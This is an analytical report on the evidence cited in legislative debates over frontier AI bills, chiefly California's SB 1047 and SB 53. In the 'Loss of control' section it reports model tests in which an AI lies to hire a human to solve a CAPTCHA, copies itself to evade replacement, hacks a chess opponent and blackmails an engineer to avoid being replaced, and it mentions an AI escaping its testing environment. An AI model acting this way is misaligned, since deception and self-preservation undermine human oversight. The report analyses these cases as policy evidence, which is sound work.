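# The evidence legislators cited in debates on frontier AI bills

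## Frontier AI bills, their records and the kinds of evidence in them

A frontier AI bill is a proposed law that would impose duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators in California, New York, the US Congress and the European Union have debated a small number of such bills since 2023. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, counted 1,102 AI-related bills in the American states in 2025. Of these, 320 concerned deepfakes and only a dozen, in nine states, were AI safety bills.

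Supporters of the bills also face an unusual problem of proof, because most of the harms at issue, such as an engineered pandemic or a model that escapes its developer's control, have not happened. Legislators who want to act on these harms cannot cite past casualties, so they cite laboratory experiments, warnings from scientists, companies' own admissions and the history of tobacco. Opponents reply that this evidence is too weak to justify a law. The central question in each debate is therefore the standard of proof, meaning how much evidence, of what kind and from whom, a legislature needs before it imposes a duty. The debate records show what people offered to meet that standard.

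### Models, compute and duties

A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models of its day. A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. California's SB 53, in the codified text at the legal database Counsel Stack, and a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), both define a foundation model this way. The models behind ChatGPT meet the definition, but a program that only recommends films does not. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written by committee staff in July 2025, lists OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of frontier models. Newer models have since overtaken all four, and this turnover makes it hard to use "frontier" in a statute.

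Legislators needed a measure that names no models, and most settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out in training a model. These are counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are calculations on the computer's version of decimal numbers. A law with a compute threshold applies above a set number of operations, which is 10²⁶ in California and a tenth as many, 10²⁵, in the European Union. The threshold is a total and not a speed. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection kept the two apart in *SB 1047* (2024). That bill set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a model and separately covered computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would need a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to bring a model up to the threshold. In July 2025,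 the committee's staff mistakenly described SB 53's threshold as operations "per second".

Drafters choose which compute counts toward the total. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) or reinforcement learning (training by reward). Compute is only a proxy, and it tracks a developer's spending more closely than a model's abilities. The staff conceded in 2024 that a 10²⁵ model might one day be dangerous and that 10²⁶ models might be harmless. Several bills therefore add a test of training cost or company revenue.

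The bills mostly require developers to disclose information. A developer typically must publish a safety framework explaining how it tests models for catastrophic risk and how it responds to the results. It must also publish a report when it releases a model, tell the government about serious incidents, and leave its employees free to report dangers. Some bills add independent audits. A few also provide for restrictions on the models themselves. SB 1047 would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or use for up to 90 days at a time, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

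### The documents a bill leaves behind

The text of a bill can contain evidence. The sponsors of S. 4214, a U.S. Senate bill, included a prediction by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Passages like this show what a sponsor chose to rely on, but nobody has to defend them under questioning.

Most of the evidence is in committee analyses, the reports that a legislative committee's staff write on a bill before a hearing or vote. In California, the writers are consultants who work for the committee; the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Agenda* (2025) for September 11 names two of them. These reports accumulate as a bill moves through the legislature. FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking site, lists a dozen for SB 53 between March 20 and September 8, 2025.

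A committee's bill analysis combines text from several sources, and a reader who attributes it all to one of them will get much of it wrong. The section headed "Author's statement" contains the words of the legislator who carries the bill, who for SB 53 is Senator Scott Wiener. Committee staff write the synopsis and the numbered comments, and long block quotations come from governors, expert reports or other committees. So the reference to "growing evidence" of severe harm in the author's statement for SB 53 is Wiener's description of what the governor's expert working group found, while the later comment about models that cheat at chess is the staff's own. The 2024 analysis of SB 1047 needs even more care because the Assembly's staff reproduced about five pages of the Senate Judiciary Committee's work. This report counts evidence repeated in this way once and credits it to whoever used it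 first.

A staff analysis shows what information members were given, but not whether they read it. Hearing transcripts show what people said, but California's rules leave little time for testimony. CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), covers the hearing on September 11, 2025, when SB 53 came back to the committee after late amendments. The chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, allowed two witnesses a side and two minutes each, for a total of eight minutes at most. Supporters made a comparison with unregulated social media, gave a count of computer chips and praised a public computing programme in New York. The first opponent, from the California Chamber of Commerce, referred members to a letter. Nobody named an experiment on a model, although the staff had described at least six in July. The July hearing was probably no less rushed, since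 CalMatters' transcript shows that SB 53 shared that day's agenda with 15 other bills.

CalMatters labels every speaker either "Legislator" or "Person". The distinction is crude but important, because the legislature may hear a witness's claim without any legislator taking it up. At the September hearing the committee's vice-chair, Diane Dixon, asked Wiener for the worst scenario he had in mind. He listed help with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and attacks on the banking system and the electric grid. Wiener told her these concerns had "come out from the labs", but he didn't name a laboratory or a study.

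Other records each come from one kind of source. Only legislators speak in floor debates, and in New York a bill's sponsor writes a memo to justify it. A veto message is a governor's letter returning a bill unsigned and giving reasons, and a signing message or approval memo gives the reasons for signing one. These messages contain the decision-maker's own explanation, but governors write them after deciding and with the public in mind. Press statements are the least constrained records. When the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act announced it through the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Representative Erin Houchin cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and no opponent could ask her for details.

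### Nine classes of evidence

An item of evidence is a fact, finding, judgment or comparison that someone offers to support a claim about a bill or the risks it addresses. An assertion without support does not count. The items in these records fall into nine classes. Most of the examples below come from staff analyses from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection and from the September hearing.

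| Class | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model test | An experiment or evaluation that measures what an AI model can do or how it behaves | Students at MIT, using chatbots, identified four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour |
| Incident | An event outside a test in which an AI system caused harm or behaved dangerously | Telephone calls in New Hampshire imitated Joe Biden's voice |
| Expert statement | An open letter, signed declaration, report or testimony in which experts give their judgment | Current and former employees of AI companies signed "A Right to Warn" in 2024 |
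| Expert survey or opinion poll | A poll of a defined group of experts with a known sample and response rate, or a poll of the public | A questionnaire to machine-learning researchers; a poll of voters |
| Forecast | A dated or quantified claim about what AI will be able to do or cause | Sam Altman of OpenAI put human-level AI possibly "a few thousand days" away |
| Analogy | An argument from another technology, industry, law or story to AI | Tobacco companies concealed what they knew about lung cancer |
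| Developer disclosure | What an AI company itself publishes about its models' risks | OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of helping novices make known biological threats |
| Economic figure | A number for money, jobs, market share or computing resources | Stanford has 300 specialised AI chips, Microsoft 1.8 million |
| Example of another law | A law, official standard or public programme on AI in another jurisdiction | The European Union set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations |

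Many items fit two classes. A sentence that makes two separable claims counts as two items. For example, Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattack skills, and added that revisions in the next few months might reach the critical level. The first claim is a developer disclosure and the second is a forecast. When the claims can't be separated, the class depends on which one the speaker is relying on.

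That rule applies mostly to system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and risks, because almost every test in them could also be classed as a disclosure. If the speaker relies on the measured behaviour, the item is a model test, with a note that the developer published it. If the speaker relies on the company's own verdict about its product, the item is a developer disclosure. The distinction matters because a critic can ask for a test to be repeated, whereas an admission's persuasiveness depends on who made it.

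A test counts as an incident if it affects people or systems outside the test. The escape that Houchin described is therefore an incident, although it began in a testing environment. So is an experiment that the staff cited in 2025, in which researchers secretly used chatbots to argue with Reddit users. Laws about AI count as examples of other laws, while laws about drugs or cars count as analogies. An executive's opinion counts as a forecast if it includes a date or a number, and otherwise as an expert statement. A letter with several hundred signatures never counts as a survey, because nobody knows how many people declined to sign.

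Of all the evidence, expert reviews most often fit more than one class. The International AI Safety Report, by nearly 100 experts from 30 countries, counts as an expert statement when someone cites its overall judgment, but a citation of a single finding belongs in the same class as that finding.

### A passage classified item by item

The July 2025 analysis of SB 53 contains two paragraphs under the heading "Loss of control". The staff first described a system that Amodei had once trained to play a boat-racing video game. It learned to circle in a harbour collecting points instead of finishing the race. This is a model test, but a remote one, because the system was a game player rather than a general-purpose model and the staff took the story from a popular book. The staff then used an analogy, Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which an enchanted broom fetches water until it floods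 the workshop. The paragraph ends with a warning that such misalignment "could prove catastrophic". The warning has no date, number or source, so it is argument rather than evidence.

The second paragraph opens with the claim that some AI systems have shown rudimentary abilities to evade human oversight. The staff's footnote leads to eight pages of the International AI Safety Report, so the claim rests on the experts' general assessment and counts as an expert statement. Four model tests follow:

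- OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to hire a human to solve a puzzle meant to block bots, and claimed to be a person with poor eyesight.
- A model that was due for replacement inserted its code into the computer meant for its successor.
- Models that were losing at chess sometimes tried to hack their opponent.
- Anthropic's Claude 4, told that it would be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair, resorted to blackmail.

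The first and last come from the developers' own system cards. The staff cited the chess study from *Time* magazine. They added two qualifications of their own, that the behaviour had appeared in research settings and that experts disagree considerably about the risk, partly because there is little evidence. The final item is the one-sentence declaration from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, that "[m]itigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Its signatories include several hundred experts, which makes it an expert statement.

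The passage contains eight items: five model tests, two expert statements and an analogy. It has no incidents or forecasts. There are nine footnotes, but two of them define terms, and the Goethe analogy has no footnote.

### How legislatures use evidence

A tally like this shows what evidence was supplied to legislators, but not whether a test changed anyone's vote or whether the staff added it to support a decision already made. The state Senate had approved SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 before the Assembly's staff wrote their July analysis, so that analysis could not have affected the Senate's vote. A tally also does not measure the quality of the evidence. In 2024 the staff used a leak posted on Twitter to estimate how much data GPT-4 had trained on, warning in a footnote that it "may not be entirely reliable", and a tally counts that footnote the same as a journal article.

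Political scientists who study legislatures commonly distinguish three uses of research. Instrumental use applies a specific finding to a specific decision. Conceptual use changes how people understand a problem. In symbolic use, which many researchers call tactical, a legislator cites research to justify a position already held. *Use of research evidence in legislatures* (Ouimet, Beaumier and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 21 studies and found symbolic use most often. *For what purposes is research evidence used in legislatures* (Ouimet, 2023), a plainer account of the same review, links this to the adversarial character of legislative work and notes that most of the studies came from the United States.

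One large study seems to contradict them. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Conceptual Use of Research Evidence May Be More Common Than You Think* coded 786 congressional bills, hearings and floor debates on childhood obesity from 2000 to 2014. It classed 68% of 6,684 uses of research as conceptual, 13% as instrumental and only 12% as tactical. But it also found that 73% of the conceptual uses, or about half of all uses, were attempts to persuade other policymakers. A stricter coder might have called many of these tactical, so the disagreement is at least partly about definitions.

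One way to distinguish conceptual from tactical use of evidence is to look at the order in which a document presents it. Evidence that comes before the conclusion suggests conceptual use, while evidence that follows it suggests tactical use. Anyone can apply this test to a written record, but it can easily mislead, because writers can put their evidence first for effect. The 2024 analysis of SB 1047 opens with three paragraphs of an open letter, before any description of the bill, which the test would classify as conceptual use. A page later, the same staff called the bill's main requirements "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect.

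Interviews reveal motives that documents do not, and they complicate the three-way scheme. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Fresh Insights on Measuring Research Use* draws on interviews with 123 legislators in Indiana and Wisconsin, 60% of those approached, and with further groups of admired colleagues and key informants. Legislators reported uses of research that existing theories had largely missed. They cited it to earn colleagues' trust, to educate constituents and the press, and to prepare questions, including some meant to embarrass an opponent. ANSIRH, a reproductive-health research group at the University of California, San Francisco, found in its own interviews that earlier policy preferences drove state legislators' claims about abortion in both parties, and that legislators trusted personal stories more than science. Abortion is an extreme case, because positions on it hardened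 decades ago. Ouimet lists several conditions that favour evidence, one of which is that legislators have not yet formed an opinion, and many had not formed one on frontier AI in 2023.

Time and access also affect how legislators use evidence. In Finland's parliament, the window for using evidence ranges from days to months, according to *Evidence-based policymaking in the legislatures* (Policy & Politics, 2023). California's window was short in September 2025, when the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had to write a new analysis of SB 53 in the six days between its last amendments and the hearing. For *From bench to bill*, Ashtari, Barnert and Abbasi interviewed 24 California legislators and staff about health policy, with a response rate of 92%. Their table *Institutional barriers and facilitators of non-partisan research evidence use* links poor access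 to such research with too much reliance on lobbyists.

### Evidence in comments to regulators

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues made a much larger count for AI policy in the executive branch. They measured the evidence in public comments, which anyone may submit in writing when a federal agency proposes a rule or asks for information. They gathered 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests from ten agencies. After removing submissions shorter than two pages, copies from mass campaigns and a few other kinds of file, they had 2,664. Individuals had written most of the short submissions, so the sample leans towards organisations.

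A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracted each citation and the sentence around it. The researchers checked its output against 101 comments they had marked by hand. It scored between 0.81 and 0.86 on a scale that accounts for both missed and false citations, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then sorted the sources into research articles, legal citations, government resources and websites. They used pattern-matching rules first, a second model for what remained, and their own judgment where that model's classification was uncertain. Their statistical comparisons control for comment length and the habits of particular organisations.

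Businesses cited less than every other group except private individuals. In comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations made 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which usually speak for businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as their members. Preprints, papers that had not been peer reviewed when cited, made up 41.9% of research citations, and this share did not differ reliably between groups. Self-citation was common, but 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55% of it.

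Tran and colleagues interpret the pattern using a distinction between "honest brokers", who widen a decision-maker's choices, and "issue advocates", who narrow them. They call their results clear evidence that businesses act as issue advocates. That claim goes beyond their data, because they did not record which policies a comment endorsed or how it used a citation, and a group can cite many sources while arguing for one side. The counts are more reliable, and they fit poorly with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy.

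Tran and colleagues' study concerns regulators, not legislators. A federal agency must by law consider the comments it receives before it issues a final rule, but senators have no such obligation to consider a staff analysis. The study's four types describe where a source comes from, while the nine classes describe what an item is offered to prove. A source that Tran and colleagues class as a website may contain a model test, a forecast or a news story. On Congress, they cite 2025 work by Alexander Furnas and colleagues, who compared the scientific papers cited by committees and think tanks aligned with each party. Only 5% of the papers were cited by both sides.

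## California's SB 1047 in committee, 2024

The year before SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener carried SB 1047, a stricter frontier AI bill. He told the Assembly's privacy committee, in a hearing that CalMatters transcribed, that he had published an outline in September 2023 to invite comments and had received few. Heavy lobbying began only the following spring, once the full bill was before the Senate.

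The Senate Judiciary Committee approved SB 1047 on April 2, 2024, by 8 votes to 0 with some members absent, and the full Senate passed it in May by 32 to 1. The Assembly's privacy committee heard the bill on June 18, and the Assembly Judiciary Committee passed it on July 2, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reports that the bill cleared the Assembly Appropriations Committee in August with significant amendments. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists the final votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly on August 28 and 30 to 9 in the Senate on August 29. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

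### What the bill required

In its June version, the bill covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. No such model was known to exist, so nobody could yet test the models Wiener was asking legislators to regulate. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated from an investment firm's blog post that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the bill's compute threshold.

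SB 1047 defined a "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered harm on that scale from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it, and other harms of comparable gravity.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, add a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol naming the tests it would run. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and add safeguards. The bill would have barred release if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2028, an independent auditor would have had to certify compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident.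 Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The Attorney General could have sought penalties of up to 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labour, and up to 30% for later violations.

The June version would also have created a state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The August amendments removed the division and the criminal penalties for developers who committed perjury in their certifications.

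### What the staff cited for the risk

Most of the evidence of risk in the 2024 record first appears in the April analysis by staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024). The staff began with the Asilomar principles, 23 guidelines that researchers, economists and philosophers drew up at a conference in California in January 2017. About 1,200 experts had endorsed the principles, as had the Legislature in 2018. The staff added emphasis to one line, under which developers should recognise that AI's risks are "potentially catastrophic or existential". Although the principles came from experts, they are weak evidence of risk because they are aspirations written almost six years before ChatGPT and contain no findings about any system.

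The staff then quoted the pause letter of March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories they named were the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Much of the quoted passage consists of rhetorical questions, such as whether to "automate away all the jobs". The staff cited nothing beyond the letter to support the passage's one factual claim, that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks.

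The bill's supporters relied most on the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk, published in May 2023. The statement gives no probability, date or mechanism, so its weight comes entirely from its signatories. Two of them, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Others ran OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which the bill would have regulated. By signing, these executives made a kind of admission about the risks of their own technology, although a sceptic might think they were promoting how powerful it is.

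Only one item in this group contains an argument as well as a warning. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had written in March 2024 that lawmakers should not wait for concrete harms. He reasoned that AI develops faster than policy, that nobody can predict well what a new system will be able to do, and that models spread quickly once they exist, so regulation that waited for harm would "almost certainly" come too late. This is the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late. Scharre's premises support having some framework ready, but they do not show how likely a catastrophe is. Without knowing that, a legislator cannot tell how much cost or restriction the framework should impose.

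The staff also quoted TechEquity, a California advocacy group, on the principle that developers should carry the burden of showing that their tools do no harm. SB 1047 partly applied this principle.

The Assembly's staff copied all of this in June and added "A Right to Warn", a letter from AI companies' employees published about two weeks earlier. The letter lists risks ranging from entrenched inequality to the loss of control of AI systems, "potentially resulting in human extinction". It also says that the companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and only weak obligations to share what they know. The signatories had firsthand knowledge of the companies' conduct, so the letter is better evidence for the bill's whistleblower and reporting duties than for its ban on releasing dangerous models. The staff's summary, however, focused on the extinction risk and praised the amended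 bill as a strong framework for addressing it.

Sorted into the nine classes, with repeated items listed only under April, the evidence in the two analyses looks like this.

| Class | April, Senate Judiciary | Added in June, Assembly privacy committee |
|---|---|---|
| Model test | Unnamed demonstrations of AI agents, in a sponsor's letter | None |
| Incident | None | None |
| Expert statement | Asilomar principles; pause letter; extinction statement; Scharre's report; endorsements by Hinton and Bengio | "A Right to Warn" |
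| Expert survey or opinion poll | None | None |
| Forecast | Opponents: compute thresholds will be obsolete "within a year" | None |
| Analogy | Extinction risk set beside pandemics and nuclear war | None |
| Developer disclosure | Sam Altman's account of how OpenAI tested GPT-4 | OpenAI's remark on how little fine-tuning changes a model |
| Economic figure | Meta was seeking 350,000 AI chips; a Stanford language group had 68 | Leaked figure for GPT-4's training data |
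| Example of another law | President Biden's executive order; federal risk framework; White House commitments | The European Union's threshold |

The chip figures, which the Senate's staff took from the *Washington Post*, were among the firmest numbers in the April analysis, and they supported the case for CalCompute rather than for the safety rules. The row for incidents is empty. The closest the staff came to citing an incident was a joke in their summary that AI had been used to "upgrade the Pope's fashion", which referred to a faked photograph.

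For the July hearing, consultants to the Assembly Judiciary Committee wrote that AI presented "unprecedented opportunities and significant challenges" and that highly trained models could behave unpredictably, as quoted in California Insider's *California Bill to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Heats Up AI Debate*. These remarks are too general to count as evidence.

### Tests without results

Neither the April nor the June analysis reports any results from tests for dangerous abilities. The state Senate's staff quoted Altman's testimony to the US Senate that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4, with outside experts probing it for problems that included information on weapons. Altman did not say what the experts found. The staff also printed a letter from the Center for AI Safety that quoted METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests models for their developers.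 METR's researchers had written that for systems more capable than GPT-4 it was "no longer obvious" that the systems could not copy themselves or cause catastrophic harm. This is a judgment by people who had run tests, so it counts as an expert statement.

The third passage, Wiener's explanation of the 10²⁶ threshold, is the most careful argument for the bill in either document. He wrote that a model's average performance rises predictably with training compute, but its performance on any one task is harder to predict. He added that tests by developers and independent auditors suggested that existing models lacked hazardous capabilities but showed "warning signs" that much larger ones might have them. He concluded that it was prudent to test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations before releasing them. This modest conclusion follows from his premises, since testing is needed to find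 abilities that nobody can predict. But Wiener did not identify the tests or the warning signs, and the staff did not ask him in print to do so.

METR's policy director, Chris Painter, attended all three hearings to answer technical questions. Legislators called on him once, in June, when Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked how long safety tests took and what they involved. Nobody asked him what the tests had found. In July, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told the Assembly Judiciary Committee that he had helped create the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of questions that measures a model's hazardous knowledge. He mentioned it as a credential and gave no model's score, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024).

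### The survey nobody cited

The staff could also have cited *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues published in January 2024, three months before the first hearing. In autumn 2023 they had sent a questionnaire to researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 answered, a response rate of about 15%. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

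These figures would have given legislators some idea of how common the worry was among researchers, which they could not learn from the open letters. The survey would also have helped opponents, because 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

The survey had weaknesses. Researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond, and expertise in building AI systems is not expertise in forecasting their effects. The answers also changed with the wording. Respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but even odds that every occupation would be automated only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. No question covered a compute threshold or a California bill. The survey could have supported the claim that many researchers consider extinction a serious possibility, but little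 more.

### The fine-tuning arithmetic

The most original evidence in the June analysis concerns fine-tuning and counts against the bill as drafted. SB 1047 made the original developer responsible for later versions of its model, including versions that other people had fine-tuned. Responsibility passed to whoever did the fine-tuning only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 30% of the original training compute for a model that had just crossed the 10²⁶ threshold.

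The Assembly's staff doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety when so little fine-tuning can start to change its behaviour, and they compared the amounts of text involved. According to leaked specifications, GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, which are words and fragments of words. OpenAI had said that its models' behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. At about 2,048 tokens each, 100 examples come to roughly 200,000 tokens, so the original training used about 65 million times as much text.

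The size of what the staff called "a clear disconnect" can be estimated. For a given model, training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens processed, because each token passes through the same network. A fine-tuning run that used 30% of GPT-4's training compute would therefore process about 3.9 trillion tokens. That is nearly 20 million times the 200,000 at which behaviour begins to change, so someone could have altered a model with a tiny fraction of the compute that would have made them responsible for it.

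The 13 trillion figure comes from a poor source, the leak on Twitter, which OpenAI had not confirmed. The staff nevertheless thought the figures "likely in the right ballpark". A rough figure is enough for this argument, because the ratio would still be at least 6.5 million to one if the leak were wrong by a factor of ten.

OpenAI's remark is the weaker support, even though it comes from the company itself. It refers to the company's models in general and to any change in behaviour, such as a new tone of voice or a preferred format. It does not show that 200,000 tokens can turn a safe model into one that helps build a weapon. The staff acknowledged this indirectly when they wrote that it "may also become apparent" how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe. The comparison shows that the threshold had no basis in what was known about fine-tuning, but it does not show where a better threshold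 would lie.

Perhaps no threshold would have worked. A lower one would have eased the burden on the original developer, but it would also have imposed a frontier laboratory's duties on startups and hobbyists who made small changes. The chosen threshold was a fixed number, so it would have been only 3% of the original compute for a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, yet it was about three times the entire training compute of the best models then in use.

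The committee responded by letting the Frontier Model Division revise the thresholds from 2027, in line with the scientific literature. The 3 × 10²⁵ threshold would apply until then.

### Assurance before training

Opponents' strongest argument was about timing. The April version of the bill required a developer to consider, before training began, whether it could make a "positive safety determination", a finding that the developer could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, called this a "perpetual catch-22". The coalition argued that a developer could not test a model without training it, and could not train it without first making the determination.

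The Senate's staff replied that the coalition had misread the bill, which required a developer only to determine *whether* it could make such a finding. A developer that could not make the finding could still train the model after putting security measures and a safety protocol in place, and the staff expected most developers to take this route. The reply was right about the usual route but left out a duty included in the staff's own summary of the bill. Developers were not to begin training if there remained an unreasonable risk that someone could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. The bill could therefore have barred a developer from training a model, and the developer would have had to judge the risk before there was a model to examine.

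At the April hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), a witness for the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, said that even the people who build AI models do not understand parts of how the models reach decisions. She argued that this makes it nearly impossible to assure that a model stays below a hazard threshold. Few AI researchers would dispute her premise. It is a reason not to demand assurance in advance, but it is also a reason to test models, so the bill's supporters could have cited it as readily as its opponents.

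By June the Assembly's staff agreed with the trade associations' coalition about the timing. They wrote that developers had to make the assessment "before a model has been trained—that is, before it exists", and called this confusing. The committee deleted the provision, by then called the "limited duty exemption". The provision had exempted developers that could make the finding from most of the bill's other duties, so after the deletion every developer of a covered model had to write a protocol and assess its model.

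They remained opposed. In July their witness, Laura Bennett, told the Assembly Judiciary Committee that the bill made developers "guarantee" that they could prevent certain harms. She compared this to making the designer of a powerful engine certify that nobody would ever build an unreasonably dangerous car around it. Wiener answered that the bill contained no guarantee, and that engine and aircraft makers do have to follow safety rules in design, whatever a reckless driver or pilot may do later.

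"Guarantee" was an overstatement, because the June text required "reasonable assurance". Wiener had also overstated his side when he told the privacy committee that a developer who had done the evaluation was "protected". An evaluation alone would not have been enough, because the bill also required safeguards and prohibited release where an unreasonable risk remained.

### Whether to wait for harm

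Many of the legislators' questions were about whether to delay. In June, Irwin said opponents thought the bill was premature and asked Wiener what harm there was in waiting. Wiener replied that lawmakers had waited to act on data privacy and social media until the damage was done. Ari Kagan, a startup founder who testified for one of the bill's sponsors, said opponents wanted to wait for "an AI Chernobyl or Three Mile Island". Kagan also conceded that current models did not pose the risks the bill addressed, such as a new pandemic or the loss of the state's electric grid, but said the next generation might.

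Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the fullest answer from the bill's opponents. He told the July hearing that the bill would regulate "hypothetical risks" with hypothetical tests. He said the state should first fund public benchmarks and research into how models work. Developers would then compete to do well on the benchmarks, and if some refused to be tested, the state could make testing compulsory. He added that nobody had regulated cars in 1900.

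Assemblymember Damon Connolly asked whether that meant waiting for a catastrophe. Wiener said that by the time the government regulated cars, in the 1960s, a massive number of people had died. The history of the car could support both men's arguments because it concerns the consequences of waiting, which depend on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Regulators could count car crashes, but nobody in the room had an equivalent figure for AI.

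The Chamber of Progress had made the same objection more bluntly in writing, calling the threats nightmare scenarios with "no basis in reality". The Senate's staff answered that this stood in direct contrast to what industry leaders and leading academics had said in public. They quoted the extinction statement again, along with endorsements of the bill from Bengio and from Hinton, who called the risks "very real". These quotations show that serious people disagreed with the Chamber, but the staff relied on those people's reputations to answer a question of fact.

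Supporters had a stronger case when they argued that testing was feasible. Wiener said repeatedly that the large laboratories had promised to do safety evaluations, first at the White House and then at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Those promises made it hard for the laboratories to call testing impossible. Connolly asked the opponents whether it was enough to rely on the promises. Hendrycks said it was not, and cited Meta's disbanding of its responsible AI team and the departure of safety staff from OpenAI.

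Little of the evidence that legislators themselves offered was about frontier models. Senator Dave Min joked about *Terminator 2*, then said that state regulators had handled the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank badly, partly because California paid them less than the federal government paid its own. He said the same weakness could reduce AI rules to a box-ticking exercise for companies. Senator Roger Niello recommended *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a computer kills astronauts, but withheld support for the bill because a law in one state could not stop dangers that arose elsewhere. Senator Aisha Wahab mentioned real ransomware attacks on cities, though nobody at the hearing attributed them to AI. In June the privacy committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that nobody had objected to her about the definition of critical harm. The two sides disagreed about whether the bill was a sensible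 way to prevent such harm.

### Open models, startups and the cost of compliance

Opponents also argued that the bill itself would do harm. Open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and alter, feared liability for what others did with them. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a vice-president of Meta, which releases such models, wrote to lawmakers that the bill would make AI "less safe", endanger the open models that small businesses rely on, and depend on "standards that do not exist". The committees addressed part of the developers' concern by limiting the shutdown duty to copies that a developer still controlled. The worry about responsibility for altered copies lasted longer, and the staff's fine-tuning calculations had made it more credible.

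To support the open-source argument, Stoica cited Chatbot Arena, a ranking of models that his laboratory had helped create, which placed three Chinese models among the top six open ones. He predicted that if the bill passed, everyone would be using open models developed overseas, probably in China, within a year. The ranking was good evidence that Chinese developers were already competitive, but it did not show how the bill would affect American developers. Later events have not supported the prediction, since the bill never became law and the best open models were Chinese by 2026 anyway.

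On startups, the Chamber of Progress argued that the bill built a "regulatory moat" around big companies, because its duties fell on newly trained models and largely spared "derivative" ones, meaning copies and adaptations of existing models. Its witness added that computing power grows so fast that new firms would reach the 10²⁶ threshold within about two years. Wiener noted that the Chamber's members included Google, Meta and Amazon, and that the big companies were the ones complaining that the bill favoured them, which bears on the Chamber's motives. On the merits, an established company that trained a new model would have faced the same duties as a newcomer. The claim about computing power was sound in April, when the bill had no minimum cost. By June, a $100 million minimum had largely answered it, because as prices fell, a model that cost less than that would be outside the bill's scope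 even if it passed 10²⁶ operations.

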